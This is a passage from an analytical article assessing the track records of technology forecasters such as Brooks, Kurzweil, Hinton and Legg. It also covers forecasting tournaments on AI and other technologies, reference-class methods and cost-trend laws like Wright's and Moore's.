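His caution about home robots has also held. He expected that before 2026 no lab would demonstrate a robot that could get around almost any American home, with its steps and clutter, and that no affordable product would be available before 2035. In July 2026 he still knew of no such demonstration. He doesn't count small four-legged robots, which can climb stairs, because he thinks they are unsafe around children and can't do anything useful in a home, though his 2018 prediction included neither requirement.

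Brooks (2026) explains in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* why he expects delays. He thinks a research idea takes 10 to 20 years to become a solid laboratory demonstration, and that even software then typically needs 20 years or more to spread widely. He thinks reshaping the economy takes over 50 years of large-scale use. Publicity moves much faster, and he argues that people mistake its speed for the speed of the technology.

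The rule worked for robots and cars but not for chatbots. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users within three years of its launch because people could use it on phones they already owned, without reorganising a business around it.

### Which predictions events overtook

In 2018 Brooks wrote that no major American city would have a driverless taxi service that let passengers choose their pick-up and drop-off points freely before 2032. In January 2025 he conceded that Waymo's service in San Francisco "looks and feels like this", eight years early. He did not count the prediction as a plain miss, because people help the cars remotely and the cars don't always stop where the passenger wants.

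Brooks objected to remote help before Waymo had a public driverless service, writing in January 2019 that "driverless" also ruled out a person operating the car from a distance. But the looser definition he adopted in July 2026 lets Waymo count. He introduced it for his prediction about 50 cities, which was safe under either definition. If it also applies to his 2032 prediction, his remaining defence, that Waymo sometimes stops down the street, is weak.

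Two of his other verdicts on cars are also debatable. He predicted that there would be no driverless taxi service of any kind in a major city before 2021, though his 2020 scorecard gives the year as 2022. Waymo opened its service to the public in the Phoenix suburbs in October 2020, but Brooks had already argued that one of those suburbs, Chandler, was too small to count. He also predicted that driverless delivery vehicles would not operate even in a small part of a major city before 2023. In 2021 Nuro began delivering pizzas in a Houston neighbourhood in small driverless vehicles, which comes close to contradicting him.

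His AI predictions depended even more on interpretation. He said that by 2020 the popular press would be running stories that the era of deep learning, the use of many-layered neural networks, was over. In January 2021 he marked this right because publications such as The Economist had accepted that deep learning was oversold, which is a much milder claim. The prediction was about press stories, so it could be right even though the era of deep learning was not over. Less than two years later ChatGPT, a deep-learning system, set off the biggest boom the field had seen.

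He also predicted that a "next big thing" beyond deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027. *Predictions Scorecard, 2023 January 01* (Brooks, 2023) includes his comment from a year earlier that the candidates all came out of deep learning, so there was still no completely new idea. In January 2024 he decided that the next big thing was large language models. These are deep neural networks, so by his standard from two years before, they wouldn't count and the prediction would still be open. He was right in 2018 that researchers had already published papers on the next big thing, because the key paper on the design behind language models came out in 2017.

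Brooks was harder on himself over conversational agents. He had predicted that by 2025 companies would have deployed an agent that carries long-term context and doesn't easily fall into recognisable patterns. In January 2026 he marked this as too optimistic, because language models had no real memory of events. By then the main chatbots could store facts about a user from one conversation to the next, and many users would have said the prediction had come true on time. Brooks decided both doubtful cases by concluding that the technology hadn't really arrived, which helped his score on taxis and hurt it on chatbots. This suggests that his marking favours his view of technology more than his reputation.

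He has been less careful outside the tables. In January 2023 he wrote that large language models "may find a niche" but that their novelty would wear off. A niche is hard to reconcile with the mathematics that AI produced in 2026. The Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) quoted his warning that another "AI winter", a collapse in funding and interest, might be just around the corner. The article also suggested that sceptics had felt vindicated when regulators ordered GM's Cruise robotaxis off the streets, but Waymo gave about four million rides in 2024.

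### Ray Kurzweil's score

The inventor Ray Kurzweil expects technology to arrive early, and he gives himself almost exactly the same score as Brooks. He argues that progress in computing, medicine and much else is exponential and that each advance speeds up the next. By his own count, 115 of his 147 predictions were correct and another 12 were "essentially correct", meaning off by a year or two, for a total of 86%. Peter Diamandis, who co-founded Singularity University with Kurzweil, has publicised the figure widely.

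The programmer Dan Luu put Kurzweil's accuracy at 7%. He used the list of predictions that Diamandis had cited and judged each one as written. Luu took his forecasters from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists because he wanted to test people somebody else had chosen. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford University, asked one panel of volunteers to rate the predictions for 2009 in a book Kurzweil published in 1999, and another panel to rate those for 2019.

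| Who scored | Predictions | How | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 147 | Near misses count | 86% |
| Kurzweil | 147 | Near misses don't count | 78% |
| Luu | 59 | As written | 7% |
| Luu | 62 | Including doubtful cases | 11% |
| Armstrong's volunteers | 105, for 2019 | Share of all ratings that were "true" | 12% |
| Armstrong's volunteers | 105, for 2019 | Predictions whose average rating was "true" | 3% |

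Near misses explain only eight points of the difference between Kurzweil's and Luu's scores. Most of the rest comes from which predictions they counted and how literally they read them. Luu's list leaves out one of Kurzweil's best forecasts, made in 1990, that a computer would beat the top human chess player by 2000, and some of his worst, such as a life expectancy of over 100 by 2019. The predictions that Luu accepted were mostly unadventurous, such as the forecast that cochlear implants, which restore some hearing to deaf people, would be in wide use by 2019.

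The volunteers' two figures come from the same ratings, on a scale from 1 (true) to 5 (false). Luu calls the 12% meaningless, because the volunteers chose which predictions to skip and nobody balanced which volunteers rated which predictions. That seems too harsh. If the skipping was unrelated to the outcomes, 12% is a fair estimate of how often a volunteer would call a prediction true. The 3% is too strict, because it counts only predictions whose average rating rounds to "true". If four people rate a prediction true and one rates it false, the average is 1.8, which rounds to "weakly true". Even so, both figures are far from Kurzweil's own.

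Luu also explains one of the misses. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year each year and that within ten years it would be rising by more than a year each year, so anyone still alive then could expect to live indefinitely. According to Luu, the actual annual rise was about 0.2 years in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, and much of the worldwide rise came from poorer countries catching up. By 2016 Kurzweil had moved the date from 2011 to 2029, a delay of 18 years over a 15-year period.

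Ray Kurzweil's poor record on such predictions doesn't mean his best-known one, that computers will match human intelligence by 2029, is wrong. It seemed far-fetched in 1999 but seems much less so now.

### Did past futurists do well?

Holden Karnofsky, who then ran Open Philanthropy, reviewed old forecasts to decide how far to trust long-range forecasts about AI. He concluded that past futurists had done reasonably well and rated Kurzweil between "mediocre" and "fine". He argued that if casual forecasters had done that well, people who gather evidence, state probabilities and train their calibration should do better.

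Luu disputes both steps. Karnofsky's evidence included a study by the consultancy Arb Research of predictions by the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Arb sorted them into right, wrong, and "ambiguous or near miss". Karnofsky excluded the last group from his percentages, while Luu counts a near miss as a miss. Arb also accepted some statements that something "may well" happen, which Luu would not score because no outcome could refute them. Luu says counting near misses as misses lowers the three writers' scores substantially, though they still do much better than Kurzweil.

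He seems right about near misses if the question is how often forecasters get a dated prediction right. Karnofsky's approach is more defensible if the question is whether they roughly foresaw what was coming, since an event that arrives three years late was still worth preparing for. But Karnofsky didn't separate the two questions, and he used the generous scores to support forecasts that give specific probabilities for specific years.

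Luu objects to the second step because stating probabilities does not make a guess more accurate. Karnofsky relied on a long report that gave "transformative" AI about a 50% chance by 2055 and an 80% chance by 2100. The report's model can give anything from 34% to 88% for 2100, depending on how much cheaper computing becomes after 2025. Luu says the person who estimated future computing costs was not an expert on computer chips. He also suspects Karnofsky of leaning towards early dates. AI has since advanced faster than most experts expected, so such a lean may have done little harm, but that doesn't make the cost estimate any better founded.

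### Hinton on radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans. He called it "completely obvious" that deep learning would be better than them within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. Both periods are now over. Someone who gives a 99% chance to an event that doesn't happen gets a Brier score of 0.98, almost the worst possible.

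Demand for radiologists grew instead. American hospitals offered about 1,200 training places in diagnostic radiology in 2025, a record, and still struggled to fill jobs. The New York Times reported that year that the Mayo Clinic employed more than 400 radiologists, 55% more than in 2016, and used over 250 AI models in radiology. Hinton told the newspaper that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the analysis of images. He said he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

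That defence is partly fair. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, breast screening with AI support found 29% more cancers and cut the number of readings by 44%, although radiologists still read the scans. AI did become very good at some of the work. But radiologists also examine patients, advise other doctors and take legal responsibility for a diagnosis, and cheaper readings can lead hospitals to order more scans. Hinton forecast what AI would be capable of, but his advice to stop training people was about employment. A student who followed it in 2016 would have missed the chance to qualify in the early 2020s, during a shortage of radiologists.

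### Legg's date for human-level AI

Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, made one of the few early AI forecasts with a full probability distribution. At the end of 2011 he wrote on his blog that he was again leaving his prediction for human-level AI unchanged. The prediction was a log-normal curve, which has a long tail of late dates, with a peak at 2025 and a mean of 2028. If the curve starts at the date of the post, its median is about 2027, and 90% of the probability lies between about 2020 and 2040.

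That was far earlier than most researchers expected. Respondents to the 2016 survey gave a 50% chance by 2061, though for a more demanding definition. Legg has kept to his date, and in November 2026 he still gave more than a 50% chance of a minimal version before 2028.

Legg also predicted an impressive "proto-AGI" within eight years, a system that would learn basic vision, hearing, movement and language. The nearest match is probably DeepMind's Gato, a single network that could caption images, chat, play video games and stack blocks with a robot arm. It appeared in May 2022, more than two years late, and it didn't process sound.

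Legg's main forecast can't be scored yet, and its distribution is so wide that human-level AI could arrive in 2035 without discrediting it. Scoring will also be difficult because "human-level" is loosely defined, so Legg and a sceptic could disagree in 2028 about whether the same system qualifies. Still, Legg has kept the same date, while ITER's dates have slipped. People remember his forecast partly because it now looks good, and researchers who named earlier or much later years have received less attention.

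### What a personal record can show

Brooks and Kurzweil disagree about how fast nearly everything will happen, yet by their own counts they were right 85% and 86% of the time. A success rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing who chose the questions and how hard they were. Luu's extreme example is the economist Bryan Caplan, who had won all 23 of his settled bets, mostly by betting against people who had made unrealistic claims. He was lucky to win one of them, a bet that no large country would leave the European Union before 2020, because Britain left a month into that year. His record is good evidence that he can judge which claims are foolish, but he would rarely be the first to predict a big change.

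Brooks's 34 decided dates also amount to fewer than 34 independent tests. Most of the ten on cars depended on whether driverless cars would spread slowly, so being right about that earned him several marks. His record supports trusting him on robots and the deployment of machines, where he has worked for decades and publicly contradicted people who turned out to be wrong. It gives little reason to trust him on language models.

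Readers also can't see forecasts that people decided not to publish. Brooks says that in 2018 he almost predicted when bitcoin, then at about $14,000, would fall to $200. He left it out because he knew nothing about pricing cryptocurrencies, and in January 2026 he called that a wise decision. But in January 2023, when bitcoin was worth about $16,500, he had predicted that existing cryptocurrencies would "fade away and lose their remaining value". Even after the crash of December 2026, bitcoin was worth more than twice as much as when he made that prediction.

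## Forecasting tournaments scored against outcomes

Brooks and Kurzweil chose and graded their own predictions. In a forecasting tournament, an organiser writes the questions, everyone answers the same ones, and a formula chosen beforehand scores the answers. This removes most disputes about whether one forecaster had easier questions than another.

### How a tournament works

The organiser publishes a question with a deadline and resolution criteria, for example whether a company will launch a certain service by the end of the year. Forecasters enter a probability and can revise it until the question closes. Once the event happens or the deadline passes, the organiser scores every forecast, usually with the Brier score or a similar rule.

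Forecasters can revise their forecasts, so the forecasting platform Metaculus weights each one by how long it stood. Suppose an event happens, and a forecaster had given it 40% for one day and 90% for the next two. The squared errors, or Brier scores, are 0.36 and 0.01, so the overall score is (0.36 + 2 × 0.01)/3, or about 0.13. Forecasters gain more from predicting an event early than from moving to 99% once it is in the news. For a date or a quantity, forecasters spread their probability over the possible values. Metaculus treats this as many yes-or-no forecasts ("before 2020?", "before 2021?") and averages their Brier scores.

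The Brier score rewards honest forecasts, so a forecaster paid according to it has no reason to exaggerate, unlike an executive with a product to sell. Prizes can weaken this incentive if only the top few people win money, because someone far behind has a better chance of winning with an extreme guess than with an honest one.

### What the early tournaments showed

In 2011 IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, began a four-year forecasting tournament on geopolitical and economic questions. *Asking Better Questions* (2023) describes how Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers recruited online volunteers and won easily, beating even the intelligence services' own analysts. They put the top 2% of their volunteers, whom they called superforecasters, in teams to share information and criticise each other's reasoning.

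The superforecasters kept outperforming the others in later rounds, which suggests that their results were not just luck. Combining forecasts also improved accuracy. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) gives a score of 0.146 for the superforecasters' combined forecasts and 0.195 for those of regular forecasters, which means the superforecasters' error was a quarter smaller. It also notes that the superforecasters were a tiny part of a group who had volunteered because they liked forecasting, and that real decisions seldom come as neatly defined questions.

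Most of the tournament questions closed within about a year and concerned elections, conflicts and economic figures. The tournaments produced almost no scored forecasts on self-driving cars, fusion, blockchain, quantum computing or AI.

SciCast was an IARPA-funded prediction market for science and technology. George Mason University's *SciCast crowdsources forecasts on science and technology events and innovations* (2014) explains that anyone who disagreed with the current probability could enter another, and the software would adjust the combined forecast. According to IARPA, more than 10,000 scientists and engineers took part, the market covered over 700 questions, and the forecasts beat accuracy benchmarks by "up to 40%", which is a best case, not an average.

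One of the first questions was whether Amazon would use drones for commercial deliveries by the end of 2017, and the market put the chance slightly above 50%. Amazon delivered its first parcel by drone in December 2016, in a trial with two customers in England, but did not start regular service until years later. Whether or not the trial counts as commercial delivery, the forecast's Brier score is about 0.25, the same as for a 50% guess by someone who knew nothing about the question.

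### Technology questions on Metaculus before 2019

Metaculus opened in late 2015 and took questions with longer deadlines. The table lists eight resolved questions that it opened, or probably opened, before 2019. The crowd forecast shown for each is the last one recorded.

| Question | Opened | Crowd forecast | Outcome | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI beats a professional at Go in 2016 | December 2015 | 90% | Yes | 0.01 |
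| Fully autonomous cars by 2018 | December 2015 | 35% | No | 0.12 |
| Lee Sedol wins one of the last three games against AlphaGo | March 2016 | 25% | Yes | 0.56 |
| Self-driving ride service by the end of 2018 | March 2016 | 66% | No | 0.44 |
| First driverless cargo truck crosses the United States | January 2017 | June 2020 | No trip by January 2025 | At least +4 years |
| Bitcoin's price passes the Nasdaq share index | September 2017 | 31% | Yes | 0.48 |
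| Bitcoin Cash, an offshoot of Bitcoin, fades away | Probably 2017 | 75% | No | 0.56 |
| Quantum "supremacy" by 2025 | About 2018 | 35% | Yes | 0.42 |

The seven yes-or-no forecasts have an average score of 0.37, which is worse than forecasting 50% every time. The questions were not a random sample, and a single poor score proves little. Forecasters expected driverless vehicles too early and quantum supremacy too late, and they underestimated both cryptocurrencies.

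The one excellent score is misleading because the crowd's 90% forecast on the Go question came after DeepMind announced that AlphaGo had beaten the European champion. The question had opened a month before the announcement, in December 2015. Over the question's whole life, the crowd scored −4.4 on a scale where a constant 50% forecast scores 0.

On all eight questions, the combined forecast still beat the average participant, mostly because of how averaging works. If one person forecasts 20%, another forecasts 80% and the event happens, their Brier scores are 0.64 and 0.04, which average 0.34. The average of their forecasts, 50%, scores 0.25. Metaculus uses the median instead of the average, which usually has the same effect.

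Other early questions have no score. In *50 qubit universal quantum computer*, Anthony (2017) asked when someone would build such a machine, and the crowd's median was January 2020. Metaculus resolved it as "ambiguous" in May 2018, by which time IBM, Intel and Google had all announced chips of about that size or larger but published little on how well they worked. Metaculus' *When will the first 100 Megawatt fusion-based electrical generation facility* (2016) is still open, with a median of November 2041, far later than any date the fusion companies gave. Anthony (2017) also asked when half of new American cars will be fully autonomous. The median is December 2031, which looks much too early now that Waymo and Tesla together run only a few thousand robotaxis.

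Whether a forecast counted as correct could depend on the question's resolution criteria. Metaculus ruled that no self-driving ride service was available by the end of 2018. But Good Judgment Open, a public platform run by the company that grew out of Tetlock and Mellers's project, ruled in March 2018 that Waymo had launched a driverless service open to the public. It counted Waymo's Early Rider trial, and its rules allowed a safety operator in the car outside the driver's seat. A 2016 question on the same platform, *Before 2017, will Google announce that it will conduct public testing*, closed as "no" after three and a half months. Google's project, by then called Waymo, invited the public into its test cars about four months after the deadline.

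### The wider record on AI questions

Peter Mühlbacher and colleagues at Metaculus analysed a larger set of 152 resolved AI questions. On the 64 yes-or-no questions, the crowd scored 0.207, and a version that gave more weight to forecasters with good records scored 0.182. On the 88 questions about dates and quantities, the crowd scored 0.096, compared with 0.172 for a forecast that spread the probability evenly over the allowed range.

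A critic had called the yes-or-no forecasts "near chance", based on a smaller sample that scored 0.237. Mühlbacher and colleagues replied with a simulation. If every event had happened with exactly the probability that the crowd gave it, the crowd would still have scored worse than its actual 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time. A well-calibrated crowd might therefore get this score on hard questions, though it is only 17% better than the score from giving every question a 50% chance. Open Philanthropy notes that the AI forecasts scored worse than the average for all topics on the site.

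*An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions*, by Charles Dillon, looked for bias in an earlier set, from about 2021. Of 41 questions asking when something would happen, only seven had resolved, six of them earlier than the crowd expected. Dillon recognised this as the bias towards early surprises that Lehmann later measured, so he also counted the questions that should have resolved by then. The crowd had given 11 questions at least a 25% chance of having resolved, which implies nearly six resolutions even on the lowest reading of the probabilities, but only four had resolved.

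Dillon found a similar tilt in 41 questions about whether some development would occur by a deadline less than a year away. The crowd's probabilities implied about 17 developments, and 11 occurred. He put the chance of so few at 2.5% if the questions were independent. But they probably weren't, because faster progress in AI would make many of the developments more likely at once. If every pair of questions had a correlation of only 0.1, the variance of the total would be 1 + (41 − 1) × 0.1 = 5 times as large as with independent questions, and the chance of 11 or fewer would rise to nearly 20%. Dillon rightly called the shortfall weak evidence that the crowd expected too much.

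The evidence of overconfidence is stronger. On 16 questions about quantities, the result should have fallen within the middle half of the crowd's range about eight times, but did so only twice. Eight results pointed to faster progress than forecast and eight to slower.

Dillon's data also show that a platform's usefulness depends on its record-keeping. Someone who had written many of the questions told him that up to 40 overdue ones would be resolved within weeks, but 18 months later they were still unresolved.

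### The 2022 tournament

None of these platforms scored a large group of identified experts and superforecasters on the same technology questions over several years. The closest substitute is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute began in 2022. Tetlock, the institute's president, had already argued with Karger and Atanasov in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that ordinary tournaments are poorly suited to questions about human extinction, because feedback comes slowly and there are no good short-term proxies for the long-term outcome.

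According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part in the four-month, four-stage tournament. They earned rewards for accurate forecasts and for explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. They stopped updating their forecasts on October 31, 2022, a month before ChatGPT launched.

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability each group had assigned to the AI advances that later occurred.

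| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, multiple-choice exams up to postgraduate level | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

By contrast, both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. The median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts, but the actual cost was $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture 0.32 million tonnes that year and experts expected 0.60 million, but the machines captured 0.01 million.

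In all six cases the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did. The experts were more accurate than the superforecasters on AI, where progress was fast, and less accurate on hydrogen and carbon capture, where it was slow. Experts who were more hopeful about their own fields would have produced the same results even if neither group understood technology better. The split between software and physical equipment also matches the 2016 survey of AI researchers, who underestimated AI's progress in mathematics and overestimated its progress in doing laundry.

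### Accuracy, trend lines and long-range risk

The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Educated members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, about the distance between the 50th and the 3rd percentile.

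Individual superforecasters and experts failed to beat two mechanical rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of all participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which gave weak evidence of beating the no-change rule but not the trend rule. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly. On such questions, reacting to the news mostly adds noise to a forecast. The result might differ on questions with more sudden changes.

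Short-range accuracy also didn't predict what people believed about the long run. The organisers sorted participants into four groups by accuracy and compared their estimates of how likely various catastrophes were by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero. Experts were much more worried about AI than superforecasters, and many people had hoped to use track records to decide whose estimates to trust. Four months of discussion hadn't settled the disagreement either, as neither side materially changed the other's views (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*).

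A correlation near zero doesn't show that accuracy is irrelevant to long-range judgement. The participants were similar in skill, and 38 questions give a noisy measure of it. Both would push the correlation towards zero even if better forecasters tended to hold particular views about the long run.

### How much four AI questions can prove

One could reasonably reply that only the AI questions bear on AI risk, and that the more worried group did better on those. How strongly this supports the experts depends on how closely the four outcomes were linked.

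A forecaster who held the superforecasters' average probabilities would have given all four outcomes a joint chance of 0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 × 0.023, or about 1 in 32,000, if the outcomes were independent. If they were perfectly linked, so that an Olympiad gold always came with the three benchmark scores, the chance would have been 2.3%, or about 1 in 43. The same calculation for the experts gives 1 in 500 if the outcomes were independent and 1 in 12 if they were perfectly linked. The results therefore favour the experts' probabilities over the superforecasters' by a factor of about 65 in the first case and less than 4 in the second.

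The lower figure is probably closer to the truth, because improvements in the same language models contributed to all four results, and two of the four were in competition mathematics. In effect the forecasters answered one question, whether language models would keep improving quickly after 2022, and most of them underestimated the chance that they would. A factor of 4 is weak evidence that one group forecasts AI better than the other.

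Other forecasters had made the same mistake a year earlier. *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) reports that forecasters whom its author, Jacob Steinhardt, had commissioned through the platform Hypermind underestimated progress on MATH and MMLU, and that the true scores fell in the far tail of their distributions. Steinhardt and the experts he talked to had underestimated it too. The error therefore wasn't peculiar to the 2022 participants, but evidence from a different field would add more, since these forecasts concern the same benchmarks and the same technology. On Dillon's older questions, the crowd leaned slightly towards expecting too much, so forecasters may not always underestimate AI.

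More of the 2022 questions will be resolved in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. The question will be easy to resolve, but it measures one person's opinion. Other questions, on labour force participation and software's share of the US economy, will test whether either group foresaw the effects of AI outside benchmarks.

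### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems now take part in such comparisons too. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its benchmark, which mixes questions generated from data series with questions from prediction platforms. The best, from the company Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters' median on the platform questions, which no AI system had done before. A test of whether Cassi's system was as accurate as superforecasters gave a p-value of 0.41, and the tests for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind gave 0.14 to 0.16. These values are consistent with equal accuracy but don't prove it. The company Good Judgment objected in *Not So Fast* that the superforecasters' answers dated from July 2024, when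 they had worked largely alone with little updating, whereas they usually discuss and revise their forecasts. It added that some platform questions, such as whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup, need only a sports database, and that an earlier model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was shown. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work, so it has an interest in the answer, but the institute concedes that its comparison with 2024 grows less reliable over time and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. The results are also weak evidence about forecasts for the 2030s, because a system can enter the main ranking 50 days after submitting its answers.

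## Which reference classes would have given the right answer

A good score on short-range questions is little help in judging an event ten or twenty years away. Forecasters usually look instead at a set of similar past cases, called a reference class, to estimate how likely or how slow a new case is. The base rate is how often something happened in that set. In 2015, each of the five technologies belonged to several reference classes, and forecasters could get very different answers depending on which they chose.

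### The method and its main difficulty

In the 1970s the psychologist Daniel Kahneman joined a team that was writing a textbook for Israeli schools. The members privately guessed that they needed about two years. Kahneman asked the curriculum specialist among them how similar teams had fared. The specialist recalled that about 40% had never finished and the rest had taken at least seven years. Kahneman's team finished its textbook after eight years.

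Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects, turned this idea into a procedure for planners. He and two colleagues found that nine in ten of 258 transport projects had cost more than forecast, and that the average overrun was 45% for railways and 20% for roads. A planner using his method lists the overruns of similar past projects, then adds enough to the estimate to bring the risk of overspending down to a level the funder will accept. His 2004 guidance for the British government told railway planners to add 40% for an even chance of staying within budget and 57% for a four-in-five chance.

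This works for railways because planners mostly agree on which projects are similar. A robotaxi could be classed as a computer program, a car, a transport service or a product that needs a regulator's permission, and in 2015 also as a technology featured on magazine covers. A class narrow enough that its members are really similar contains very few cases, while a wider one mixes cases that have little in common. The choice matters a lot even within energy, the natural class for fusion. In Flyvbjerg's later database, nuclear power plants ran over budget by 120% on average, and solar projects by 1%.

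### How often old technology forecasts came true

Several studies have scored large sets of old forecasts. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) checked about 300. Carie Mullins, a co-author, later scored long-range forecasts on several subjects in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (2018). *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) studied 100 innovations that the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had called very likely by 2000. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti) scored military forecasts.

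| Study | Forecasts | Who judged | What counted as a success | Share successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fye and colleagues | About 300, on technology | Analysts at a consultancy, the Tauri Group | The event came within 30% of the horizon on either side of the forecast year | 38–39% up to ten years ahead, 14% beyond |
| Mullins | 435, all ten or more years ahead | Analysts at the same firm | The same rule | 35% overall, 37% on technology |
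| Albright | 100, made in 1967 for 2000 | Eight outside experts | An average rating of "good" or better on a five-point scale | About 45% overall, 80% in computing and communications |
| Kott and Perconti | 81, made in the 1990s, mostly for 2020 | Ten senior US Army scientists | A tested system, a product on sale or a trial in use, anywhere in the world | 76%, with partial credit |

The results range from 14% to 80%, largely because the tests differ. The 30% rule allows a one-year forecast to be off by about four months, a ten-year forecast by three years and a thirty-year forecast by nine. Because the rule is stricter for short forecasts than for long ones, the fall to 14% in Fye's sample is more striking.

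Kott and Perconti used a much easier test. They set no earliest date, so a weapon that existed in 2001 would satisfy a forecast for 2020. They also required only that somebody had built the weapon, even if no army used it, and they rewrote hedged statements such as "it is possible, if sufficient progress is made" as plain predictions. Both men held senior posts at the Army's research laboratory, which benefits if long-range forecasts look useful, but they published all 81 statements for others to check.

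Mullins found no decline in accuracy at longer ranges. The success rate was 34% at ten years, 33% at 11 to 20 years and 36% beyond that. Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, had picked the source documents partly for their analytical rigour, so careful long-range forecasts may do better than the mix that Fye's team sampled. But the analysts could determine the outcome of only 57% of the forecasts that were clear enough to check, and those may have been the easier ones.

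In Mullins's sample, forecasts that extended a measured trend succeeded 48% of the time and expert opinion 16%. This is weaker evidence for trends than it looks, because the expert forecasts all came from one 1964 study by the research organisation RAND, and the trend forecasts came from three documents with success rates of 20%, 43% and 68%. Fye and colleagues used more varied sources and found that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when. A later extension to 1,055 forecasts still gave no way to predict which individual forecasts would succeed, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026).

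Fye's team and Mullins also found that events were as likely to come early as late. This can be true even though many robotaxis and reactors are late, because forecasts of things that never happened count as failures in these studies but don't add to the average lateness.

Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, argues from the wording of *The Year 2000* that Kahn and Wiener expected 90 to 95 of the 100 innovations Albright assessed to happen. About 45 did. If they gave each one a 92.5% chance, their Brier score was about 0.47, nearly twice as bad as the 0.25 they would have scored by saying 50% every time. The forecasts the panel rated highest included the "pervasive business use of computers", which is broad enough to be hard to get wrong, and those it rated lowest included human hibernation. Futurists who mark their own work report higher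 scores. Hines, for example, put his and his colleagues' accuracy at about 67% and called Albright's result a splash of cold water.

Albright and the two Army researchers studied different forecasts, but both found that those about computing, communications and related technology tended to be more accurate. Albright's panel rated fewer than half of the forecasts correct in each of the eight fields outside computing and communications. In the military set, forecasts about sensors, communications and command systems averaged 0.87, against 0.65 for weapons, armour and vehicles. Albright attributes the pattern to the fact that computers were already steadily improving and getting cheaper in 1967, which gave forecasters a trend to extend.

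### Past predictions of AI

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) examined 95 dated predictions of human-level AI made since 1950. Nobody could score most of them, because human-level AI did not exist and the dates had not passed. Armstrong instead reduced each prediction to one year, using the midpoint of any range, and the two looked at how the dates were spread. About a third of the predictions they labelled expert gave a date 16 to 25 years ahead. The 15 predictions that had already failed had much the same spread as the rest. Armstrong and Sotala also tested a popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death, but only 12 of 55 dates fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

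Armstrong and Sotala's best-known conclusion, that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts, was a mistake. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Grace (2016) noticed that the public spreadsheet had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had misread a column recording whether a prediction rested on expert authority, so Ray Kurzweil and Rodney Brooks each appeared in both groups. Sotala (2016) accepted the correction in a post with the same title. When Armstrong sorted the predictions again, the share that fell 10 to 25 years ahead was 54% among researchers working on general intelligence, 47% among futurists, 27% among other AI researchers and 13% among everyone else. Predictions still cluster in that range, but much less among AI researchers who don't work on general intelligence.

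Published predictions are also a biased sample, because people who expect AI soon have more reason to write about it. Most computer scientists in Donald Michie's survey from the early 1970s expected human-level AI to arrive after 2014, and they were right. In 2016 Open Philanthropy judged from a chart of past predictions that the median predicted date had moved back by about a year each year, as ITER's start date has done. Someone who used past AI predictions as the reference class in 2015 would have expected human-level AI to stay about 20 years away.

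### Trends in cost

Moore's law originally described the number of transistors on a chip, which doubled about every two years. In the general form used for other technologies, cost falls by a fixed percentage each year. Under Wright's law, cost falls by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles. Béla Nagy and colleagues compared such rules on past data in 2013 and found that Wright's law forecast best, with Moore's law close behind (quoted in *Technological Parasitism*, 2019). *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) also found only a slight advantage for Wright's law. The two rules predict the same trend when production grows by a constant percentage each year.

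Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how wrong such a forecast should be. They assume that the logarithm of the cost changes each year by a fixed amount plus a random shock. A forecaster estimates the fixed amount from the last *m* yearly changes and extends it *τ* years ahead. The expected squared error, measured in units of the squared size of a typical shock, is

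(*m* − 1)/(*m* − 3) × (*τ* + *τ*²/*m*)

The *τ* inside the brackets accounts for the accumulation of shocks. The *τ*²/*m* accounts for the forecaster's slight error in the slope, which matters more in longer-range forecasts, and the fraction in front accounts for having to estimate the size of the shocks too.

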